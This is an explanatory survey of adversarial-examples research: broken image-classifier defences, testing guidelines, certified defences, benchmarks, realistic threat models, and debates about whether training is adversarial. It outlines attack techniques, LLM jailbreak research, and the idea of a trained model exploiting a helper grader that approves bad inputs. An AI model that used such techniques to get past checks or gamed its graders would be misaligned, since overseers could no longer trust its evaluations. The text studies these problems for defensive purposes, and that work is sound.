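They ended by writing that a higher benchmark score is a useful result in ordinary machine learning, but that in security one also has to ask how an attacker would react to the defence.

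Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which were claimed to be robust against a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that are useless to an attacker even though the inputs that fool the model still exist. Six of the seven defences failed completely and the other failed partly.

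Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off switches. With ten switches, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually flips no switch, so the gradient is zero and can't guide an attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the switches when running the network but computed the gradient as if each switch were a smooth ramp. The defence's designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack, and the new attack reduced this to zero. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone, because the network had trained against an attack that was too weak.

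Two of the nine defences held up. One was the network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy under attack. The other used a related form of adversarial training, and its designers had made only a modest claim after testing it themselves with a strong attack.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented them all.

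One of these used an activation function with abrupt jumps to ruin the gradient. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best network. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defence was supposed to detect 71.4% of attacks by checking whether the network's scores changed oddly when noise was added. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of a genuine image from another class, and the detection rate fell to zero.

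Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was the testing method. Before publication, they offered their results to every design team. All but one agreed that the attacks worked, and that team did not reply.

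Across the three papers, 30 of 32 defences failed at least in part. This rate can't be generalised to all defences, because Carlini and Wagner took the first detection papers to appear and Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas. The 2018 paper comes closest to a fair sample, since it covered nearly every defence of its kind at one conference, though it left out two that came with mathematical proofs. Carlini worked on all three papers, so much of the evidence depended on a few people willing to spend time attacking other people's work.

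### Why a weak test overstates robustness

Suppose that a share *v* of the test images can be made to fool a model with some permitted change, and that an attack finds such a change for a share *s* of those. The tester will report a robust accuracy of

$$1 - sv \;=\; \underbrace{(1-v)}_{\text{true value}} \;+\; \underbrace{v(1-s)}_{\text{failures missed}}$$

The second term is never negative, so a flawed attack can only make the model look better than it is. For the jumping activation function, *v* was at least 99.84%, and the designers' attacks had found about half of the failures.

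Chance may push ordinary test error up or down, and a larger test set reduces this uncertainty. With 10,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most half a percentage point. But if the attack is weak, adding images makes the estimate of robust accuracy more precise while leaving it too high.

Reporting attacks separately can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, the model scores 50% against each, but an attacker who tries both will always succeed. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommended taking the most damaging attack for each image before averaging across images.

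The way researchers develop a defence makes this worse. A researcher who tries twenty designs and keeps the one that scores best under a fixed attack is selecting partly for designs that resist attack and partly for designs on which that attack happens to work badly. The second kind is often easier to build. This is another instance of Goodhart's law, since the researchers were optimising a flawed objective, robust accuracy, and exploiting its flaws without necessarily intending to.

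### Evaluation guidelines

Nine researchers from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, including people who had built defences and people who had broken them, published advice on testing in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019). They asked anyone proposing a defence to state a threat model. They also adopted Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should work even if the attacker knows how it works. A designer may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

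Some simple checks can reveal a broken attack. An attacker allowed unlimited changes should always succeed, since they can replace the image altogether. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who cannot. If any of these checks fails, the attack is flawed and the defence's score against it means little.

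Carlini and colleagues gave three reasons for testing against an adversary, only one of which involves a real attacker. The other two are to find failures too rare for random testing to reveal and to measure how far machines still differ from people, who are not fooled by small changes to an input. They conceded that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, as other researchers had already argued at length, but thought that a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail harder ones.

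Under the guidelines, designers should try as hard as they can to break their own work once they have finished it. This is only part of security mindset. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral also wanted a positive argument that the system could not fail, which a list of failed attacks does not provide.

### Defences with proofs

Certified defences do supply such an argument. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular image will alter the model's answer. The share of test images that the model gets right with a certificate is a lower limit on its robust accuracy, and the share it still gets right under attack is an upper limit. Finding the exact figure is computationally intractable in general.

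Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, is the best-known method for large networks. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the original image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share *p* of the votes, with *p* above one half, the answer cannot change for any shift shorter than

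$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the length is the ordinary straight-line distance. With σ at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, a 90% vote certifies a distance of 0.32. Certifying 0.5, a common benchmark limit, would take a vote of about 98%. More noise extends the distance but makes the images harder to classify. Because the method estimates *p* by sampling, the certificate also has a small, known chance of being wrong.

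The proof covers only the permitted changes, so it doesn't apply if an attacker rotates the picture or sticks something on it. A certified answer can also be wrong. Certification has also reduced accuracy. A certified CIFAR-10 network from 2020 classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. It is proven to classify 32.24% of the test images correctly under any permitted change, and the strongest attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a point. The network of Mądry and colleagues is about twice as accurate on unaltered images and more accurate under attack, but nobody has a comparable proof for it.

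### The worst case becomes a leaderboard

The numbers for the certified network come from *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who introduced it, noted that there were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and that it was often unclear which defences worked. To address this, they ran the same test on everyone's models. The test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Each attack runs on the images that the previous ones failed to break, and a model gets credit only for images that none of the four can break.

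Tramèr and colleagues had insisted in the same year that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues responded by excluding from their ranking models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input, because such features often defeat standard attacks without improving robustness. This was a sensible rule for a ranking, but it also excluded randomised smoothing, which they acknowledged can produce real certificates. They considered reliable scores more important than making every defence eligible.

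They also invited people to submit stronger attacks, and these have changed the ranking. One entry from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when testers used altered inputs made for a related model. A tailored attack lowered another entry's score from 75.28% to 73.10%, moving it from first place to second.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raised the opposite objection, that AutoAttack, the standard test, is unrealistically strong. It changes inputs so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of its attacks, so such attacks would seldom succeed in practice. This is a fair criticism of AutoAttack as a model of real attackers, but it is weaker as a point about defences, because AutoAttack does not try to avoid detection, and Carlini and Wagner had shown how easily detectors fail against an attacker who does.

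With RobustBench, researchers could again work as they had before 2017, using a shared dataset, a fixed test and a score to improve. They had accepted worst-case testing after agreeing on a fixed set of permitted changes to the input and a standard way to search that set.

### Harder tests without an attacker

Other researchers made their tests harder without adding an adversary. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. A standard ResNet-50 network classifies about 76% of the clean images correctly but only about 40% of the corrupted ones. Croce and colleagues included corruption tests in RobustBench and pointed out that these tests measure average-case performance, because nobody tailors the corruption to the model.

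Benjamin Recht and colleagues, also in 2019, made an even smaller change by building a new ImageNet test set that followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and by 3 to 15 points on a similar remake of CIFAR-10. Models that had done better on the old tests still did better on the new ones, which suggests that years of competition on the same images had not made the rankings meaningless. But the original scores overestimated accuracy even on new photographs gathered in almost the same way.

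Corruption tests measure robustness to distribution shift, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They suited researchers who doubted that anyone would attack their systems but expected fog and bad cameras. These tests can't reveal the rare failures that a search for worst-case inputs would find, but they also avoid the inflated robustness scores that a weak search produces.

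### Robustness scores in 2026

In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Its designers trained it with 300 million synthetic images and published it in 2024. An ordinary network scored 94.78% on unaltered images and zero under attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under attack, less than two points below their original figure despite years of stronger attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best RobustBench model scored 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack.

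Progress has slowed. The best CIFAR-10 score rose by almost 22 points between the 2017 paper and October 2020, but by only about 8 points in the next four years. The newest entries date from 2024. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training still withstands serious testing, but that it scales poorly to large models and that it protects only against the kind of change used in training.

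Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with the best ordinary model on the same data and found that the robust models trailed by an average of 7.7 to 29.5 points, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack. These gaps overstate the effect of robustness, since the best ordinary models often have better designs. Where Bunzel could compare networks of the same design, the average gap was 4 to 14 points.

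### A warning to alignment researchers

Nicholas Carlini presented this history as a cautionary tale in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He showed a defence from that year's leading computer security conference whose accuracy rose when its designers attacked it. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction helped the model, following it in the opposite direction should hurt it, so he changed one character of the code, and accuracy dropped from 92% to 5%. He said researchers had written over nine thousand papers on a problem any five-year-old can solve, and had made very limited progress.

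Carlini expected alignment researchers to have a harder time. An image is either labelled correctly or not, but nobody can write a function to check whether a language model has given instructions for building a bomb. Text also consists of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it gradually the way they can adjust a pixel. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but doubted anyone could do this for a language model. When a listener suggested that text might be easier to defend because there is less of it to alter, he agreed that it might, but said nobody would be able to tell. He advised choosing problems that do not require solving adversarial examples first.

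Carlini was also concerned with accidental failures. He argued that if somebody trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, chance will not do it either. This holds when the search is thorough, but a weak search that finds nothing gives little evidence about accidental failures, and less about a misaligned model, which might recognise opportunities that its testers had not thought of.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues also raised weak searches as a main concern in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). They reported that people were still better than automated attacks at jailbreaking language models (getting them to answer requests they are meant to refuse). Automated attacks often failed even when the model had no added defence and the attacker could write anything. Researchers therefore can't rely on one of the most useful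 checks from image research, which is that an attack with no limits should always succeed. Researchers also often used a second language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and some studies had found such judges only slightly better than guessing. Rando and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in 2025 from case studies of jailbreaks, poisoned training data and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

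Schwinn and colleagues blamed the slow progress on image defences partly on researchers who chased benchmark numbers without testing carefully. They still recommended more benchmarks that each measure one kind of harm, use open models that others can re-test, and keep public leaderboards. RobustBench partly supports this recommendation, since its rankings improved when outsiders could attack the entries. But it began with a standard attack that already worked well on most image classifiers, and Schwinn and colleagues' account implies that language-model researchers did not yet have one.

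## "Motivating the Rules of the Game" (2018): the charge that attack models were unrealistic

By the middle of 2018, researchers had proposed dozens of defences against small changes to images, and other researchers had broken 18 of them. In July, Gilmer, Adams and three colleagues (2018) asked whether anyone would carry out such attacks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they argued that most papers on these defences studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Four of the five worked at Google Brain, including Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to start this line of research.

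"Motivating the Rules of the Game" used the term "adversarial example" in the broad sense. It criticized papers that promised better security without describing an attacker. It did not criticize older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which considered real attackers, or research that studied small changes to inputs in order to understand neural networks.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they called the action space, the set of inputs an attacker can submit. They asked whether the attacker chooses the starting input or must work from a given one, and what the final input must still look like or do.

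The most restricted attacker must change an ordinary image so slightly that no person could detect the difference. Gilmer and colleagues call this an indistinguishable perturbation.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has more freedom. The stream must get past software that looks for copyrighted video, but it only has to remain watchable, so pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers put up with the result because they are on the attacker's side. Changes of this kind are content-preserving perturbations. A person who posts intimate pictures to harass somebody has the same constraint, since the victim must remain recognisable.

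Other attackers can submit anything that looks real, which Gilmer and colleagues call a non-suspicious input. Suppose cameras compare faces with a list of people banned from a building, and guards watch for odd behaviour. The banned people can choose which of them tries to enter, and that person can wear any disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face.

A spammer can compose any message that delivers the advertisement, and a malware writer can write any program that still does its damage, so these inputs are content-constrained. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face can hold anything in front of the camera, so that input is unconstrained.

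Gilmer and colleagues found plausible cases for every action space except the indistinguishable perturbation. They agreed that an attacker may gain from subtlety, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can make a visible one or start with a different image. They could not find a real product or service where an attacker lacked both options.

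They also asked whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers must choose a method before the defender builds a model, the defender can collect examples of their attacks and train on them. A defender who moves first has to withstand every method attackers might think of later. Many papers did not make clear which order they assumed. Gilmer and colleagues noted that Carlini and Wagner, who had broken ten detectors in 2017, never discussed whether those detectors might still be useful against an attacker who moved first.

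### The standard rules and the stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues found nearly the same game in well over fifty papers and called it the standard rules. The attacker may change a randomly drawn image by at most ε, and the defender's score is based on *E*_ε, the error under norm-bounded perturbation.

Of the five action spaces, these rules come closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, but they don't match it exactly because the mathematical measures of a change's size poorly predict what people see. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it alters the value of most pixels and so counts as a large change. Two altered images can also be equally far from the original by such a measure even though one looks almost the same as the original and the other looks badly damaged.

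Gilmer and colleagues then examined the scenarios researchers used to justify the rules. In the most common one, an attacker slightly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars don't recognize it. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a stop sign that had been knocked over. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and succeeds every time. Wind can also knock signs over, so designers have to build cars that stay safe when a sign is missing or the classifier fails to detect it, whether or not anyone attacks the classifier.

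The other attack scenarios were little more realistic. A driver who wants to avoid traffic tickets could print a pattern that makes a camera misread the number plate, but a person would then check the photograph. A spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat that check too. If a forger gets a cash machine to read too large an amount on a cheque, the bank is more likely to reverse the payment, because the picture of the cheque will not match the transaction. At a guarded checkpoint, an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic mask to specially patterned glasses that fool only the camera, because the mask may fool the guard too.

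In each case Gilmer and colleagues compare the effort an attack takes with the effort its alternatives take. This comparison is ordinary practice in security, but most of the defence papers had left it out. Gilmer and colleagues admit that their own examples are only sketches, and they did not analyse any of these systems in detail.

### Attacks that need no skill

An attacker can also change nothing and hope that the model gets the next image wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. It works against every defence they surveyed, because all of them made some errors on ordinary images and many made such errors more frequent.

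The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is one of these. It misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% under ordinary training, so the defence helps an attacker who submits random photographs until one is misclassified. This attacker needs about eight tries on average against the defended network and about 21 against the undefended one.

Gilmer and colleagues found people on Twitter doing something similar with *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. In a review of the paper, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a software engineer concluded that designers should worry about "an army of internet trolls" before a sophisticated opponent.

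The paper also includes a small experiment on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under the standard rules despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues left each digit and a two-pixel border around it unchanged, and let the attack alter the rest of the image without limit. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They then drew a single line across the image at a random angle, using no knowledge of the network's weights, design or training data. It took a median of six tries to cause an error.

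Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness only to changes below a fixed size, so this does not contradict them, but it does show how little their claim covers. The altered backgrounds are so far from the originals that a norm ball large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, so training the network with a larger ε could not fix the problem.

Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers who wanted to improve security to start from a real attacker, and everyone else to present their work as a contribution to machine learning and drop the claim about security. D. Sculley and colleagues had taken the first approach when they built a spam filter to handle deliberately misspelled words, which spammers were using at the time.

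Besides calling for more realistic attackers, "Motivating the Rules of the Game" suggested choosing several kinds of change that leave an image's content intact, keeping some of them out of training, and measuring accuracy on those. This would return to the kind of measurement that machine learning researchers trusted, an average over a known set of inputs. The paper favored this approach partly because the worst case under the standard rules is intractable to compute in general. It predicted that researchers who tried to estimate the worst case would keep publishing scores that others would overturn.

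### Goodfellow's dissent

In a subsection of the paper, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point. The others held that a model that errs on a larger volume of inputs should be easier to attack, and that anything that raises ordinary test error should be assumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow replied that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, because an attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, can be repeated and works on other models. For example, the one-step attack that he and his colleagues published in 2014 produces images that occupy zero volume in the space of possible images, yet they fool most undefended models, and an attacker knows exactly how to make them.

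On his view, how much ordinary accuracy to give up depends on how often attackers appear. Let *q* be the share of inputs that come from an attacker, *c* the accuracy that a defence loses on ordinary inputs, and *g* the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. The defence is worth having if *qg* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which means that

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

The paper reproduces a comparison of this kind from earlier work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. One of their robust models was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second, trained against PGD, was not the best choice at any attack frequency. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, *c* is 7.9 points and *g* is at most 45.8, so attackers would have to supply at least 15% of the inputs for the robust network to be the better choice.

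A spam filter easily meets that condition, but a program that sorts holiday photographs probably does not. The 7.1% is also based on attackers who follow the standard rules and use one particular ten-step attack. If a stronger attack reduces the gain *g*, the required share goes up. The formula counts every error equally, but an attacker will look for the errors that do the most harm, so a defence can be justified even when attacks are rare.

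Goodfellow also defended research on small changes as basic science that might help security later. In 2014, he and his co-authors had chosen norm-bounded changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems. He and his four co-authors on the 2018 paper agreed that this had not happened. The best solutions trained the network directly on the score and did not seem to protect it against other kinds of attack.

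### A contest with no limit on the attacker

Two months later, Goodfellow and five others proposed a harder test, a contest in which attackers could submit any image they liked (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*). Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in Google's announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, that real attackers often do not have to keep their changes small. The team was from Google Brain, except for Christiano, who was then at OpenAI.

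They kept the task as easy as possible. A model had to classify a picture as a bird or a bicycle, and could abstain if unsure. Attackers would have the model's code and weights. They could photograph, draw or generate a bird, and would win if everyone on a human panel agreed it was a bird but the model classified it as a bicycle. A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so each entry first had to classify 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

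Brown and colleagues wanted models that never make confident mistakes, and thought this would protect against accidents as well as attacks. Their standard is close to the strictest one for counting errors, which is the worst case over all possible inputs, but it covers only clear pictures of two kinds of object and lets a model decline to answer. With this contest, well-known machine learning researchers had adopted something like the full security standard, and Christiano's involvement connects the contest to the alignment researchers who had argued for that standard.

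A warm-up with three fixed attacks came first. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet correctly classified all the clean pictures and 92.2% of those that one attack had rotated or shifted. Under the other two attacks, which searched for small changes to pixels, it got only 1.6% and 4.0% right. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on the clean pictures and all three attacks.

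The organisers had planned to open the real contest at that point. The project page for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* still describes them as checking this entry and preparing to launch, but nobody has changed the code in Open Philanthropy's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* repository since September 2020. It seems the contest never began and nobody has tested the winning model against people free to send it any bird image they liked. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later competition on ImageNet models, in which researchers at Alibaba, Tsinghua University and elsewhere took up the idea of unrestricted attacks.

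### Research problems and real threats

Catherine Olsson, one of the contest's organisers, thought much of the confusion came from mixing up two reasons for doing the work. In a March 2019 essay, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, she wrote that adversarial examples deserve study and serious concern, but that most explanations of why they are worrying are "overly literal". In a post introducing the essay, she said that machine learning researchers usually know the difference between an unsolved research problem and a threat to a real system, but that journalists and policymakers often miss it.

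Olsson regards small-change examples as a proof of concept. If a system's safety depends on its classifier never making obvious mistakes, the examples show that the system is not safe, even if no attacker exists. Coral, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, likewise wanted passwords hashed before anyone tried to steal them. Carlini later took a similar view of a well-known picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole, but that the picture points to something fundamental about how these models behave.

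Carlini also came to agree with much of the practical complaint. In slides for a 2021 talk, *Attacks that matter*, he wrote that researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, under realistic threat models. He noted that norm-bounded changes "don't matter" for malware.

### What attackers were doing in 2022

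The 2018 critique rested mainly on thought experiments about what a sensible attacker would do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what real attackers do. Their team included people from Meta and the security firm Norton.

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. Of those, 25 had a restyled company name, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had something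 cropped, and 16 had no company name. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to defeat software that reads text in images. Nothing suggested that anyone had used a gradient, although the researchers accept that only the attackers could know for certain.

The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, which limits its support for this conclusion. If a page fooled the detector completely, the detector would have passed it as safe with high confidence, and the analysts would not have seen it. This method is therefore most likely to miss the most skilful attacks.

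The paper's account of Facebook's spam defences is better evidence that the usual threat model is wrong. Before running a classifier on a post's content, the company checks whether a program is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it is behaving unusually. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. Many academic attacks assume that the attacker can query a single classifier repeatedly and see each answer, but a spammer on Facebook can do neither.

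Researchers also tend to measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning team of two needed only 320 queries but took 42 days. A single person who needed 608 queries came third but finished in 12 days, and a real criminal would probably prefer that method.

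Apruzzese and colleagues then read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images, 20% tested a real system and 27% never mentioned costs. The habits that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised in machine learning were therefore common among security researchers too. Apruzzese and colleagues called the 2018 paper the closest to their own but too narrow, because it dealt mostly with computer vision. They still thought it proper for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge. They advised companies to estimate how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, and to pay for a defence only if the risk justifies the cost.

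### What the critique implies for misaligned AI

None of these researchers was writing about AI systems that work against their overseers, but their standard can be applied to the people who were. Gilmer and colleagues said that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of an attacker who follows them. They allowed for hypothetical future threats but wanted researchers to favour real ones. In 2018 the misaligned model did poorly by this standard, because nobody had observed one and its goals and abilities were conjecture.

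"Motivating the Rules of the Game" also said that in a useful threat model, no practical attack or defence should always succeed. Yudkowsky's Omni Test describes an opponent that always wins, but he used it to reject designs and did not propose to defend against such an opponent.

Critics have continued to demand evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made its case with vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies.

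On the other side, Gilmer and colleagues never said that researchers had been too pessimistic about attackers. They said that researchers had restricted attackers for no good reason. Removing a restriction can only make the worst case worse. If every input in a set *A* is also in a larger set *B*, then

$$\max_{x\in A}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)\neq y(x)\right]\;\le\;\max_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)\neq y(x)\right]$$

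The paper gives more support than reassurance to people who fear a very capable adversary. In the MNIST experiment, larger changes reduced accuracy under attack from 89.3% to zero. Gilmer and colleagues also cite earlier work on an artificial dataset, in which a powerful attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs.

They also describe adversarial examples as one instance of Goodhart's law, which needs no attacker, only an optimiser that exploits the model's errors. The connection is looser than it appears, and a reader of Olsson's post asked for something better than "general handwaving" about it. An attacker looks for any input that the model gets wrong, whereas an optimiser looks for the input with the highest score and does harm only if the model has scored that input too high. A model could therefore have many errors that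 an attacker would find but few that an optimiser would.

So the critique weakens the use of altered photographs as direct evidence of danger from AI, and it means that people who warn of a misaligned model must say what its goals would be and how it would act. It gives no reason to think that a system built for average conditions would hold up if such a model existed. The cost-based method of Apruzzese and colleagues does not settle the matter either. They sort attacks by whether likelihood and damage are high or low, and they count an unlikely attack that does great damage as a mild risk. That seems right for a phishing page, but the scheme has no separate category for irreversible damage.

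### Whether training "thinks back"

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, later raised a more basic objection by questioning whether there is an adversary at all while a model is in training. *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023), an essay on an interview with Yudkowsky, argued that the main task of alignment, training an AI to have good values, is unlike computer security. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will study it and it will soon block almost none. But the training process will not adapt to defeat a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time, so Pope thought such a method would be very close to a full solution.

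Pope accepts that some users try to trick chatbots into misbehaving, and that security thinking applies to such users. But he argues that the chatbot does not steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points. Extreme pain or hunger might drive almost anyone to act badly, yet nobody concludes that all people have bad values. Pope's criterion is whether a system tries to avoid the situations that would corrupt it.

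One commenter replied that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back". Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back, but that a misaligned AI would, and security mindset would then be appropriate. The commenter agreed with both points but thought they missed the difficulty. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, the commenter argued, and if most objectives that designers might choose lead to a misaligned program, the designers need security mindset when they choose the objective, before any adversary exists.

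*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that training can be adversarial without an enemy. It describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade bred insects for small adult populations. Some populations ate more of their own eggs and larvae, others developed more slowly, and others laid fewer eggs. The populations met his criterion in several ways, though nothing in the process understood his purpose. The piece argues that every training plan rests on assumptions about the data and the learning process, and that a more capable learner is more likely to discover which of them are false. Designers whose assumptions are false would therefore be safer with a weaker learner, which the piece calls an adversarial situation. A commenter pointed out that a nuclear reactor can fail because of a false assumption without understanding anything, and that an intelligent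 system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it.

Training can create an incentive to attack when one model grades another. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* notes that most alignment plans depend on helper models to train or check the main one. If the main model earns reward whenever the helper approves, it also earns reward for inputs that the helper approves by mistake. The long record of broken defences suggests that such inputs will exist.

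Gilmer and colleagues asked who moves first, the attacker or the defender, and their question helps locate the disagreement. Pope treats training as something like an attacker who has already moved, with fixed tendencies, so designers can measure how often a method fails and expect that rate to hold. This is correct if the method stays the same. But once designers have repaired a faulty objective, further training searches the repaired version for flaws too, and the old failure rate is a poor guide to what it will find, even though training has no hostile intent. Pope also grants that a bad enough failure would produce a real adversary, which makes the remaining 1% much more important than it would be in an image classifier.

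## "Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019): what adversarial examples were taken to show

Adversarial examples are puzzling even if no criminal ever alters a photograph pixel by pixel, and researchers interpreted them in two ways. The general interpretation was that a trained network's concept of a bird only partly overlaps with the human one, and that anything that searches hard enough, whether an attacker or an AI system pursuing a reward, will find where they differ. The narrow interpretation was that image classifiers respond to fine patterns people can't see, which is a defect of machine vision and reveals little about AI in general. Which interpretation is right depends partly on why adversarial examples exist, and two influential explanations appeared in 2019.

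### Errors in random noise

Classifiers make mistakes when random noise is added to a picture, and few people find this surprising. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer, Carlini et al., 2019) argued that noise and attacks expose the same errors in different ways.

In a linear classifier, a flat boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

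$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

which is the same relation that randomised smoothing uses for its certificates. With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise of this strength moves it by about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. One error in a hundred at that distance therefore implies another error 24 times closer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary, while an attacker can head straight for it.

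Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that most images came close to the linear prediction, even though the networks' boundaries are not flat. They concluded that explaining adversarial examples does not require supposing anything strange about the networks. The formula also implies that robustness requires a very low error rate in noise. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away instead of 0.23, a linear classifier could fail on only about one image in 3.5 million under the same noise.

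This links attacks and accidents more closely, since both depend on the same set of errors. Ford and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a defence also test it on corrupted images such as those in ImageNet-C. They did not explain why classifiers fail in noise.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT, including Mądry, argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the right label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

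They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

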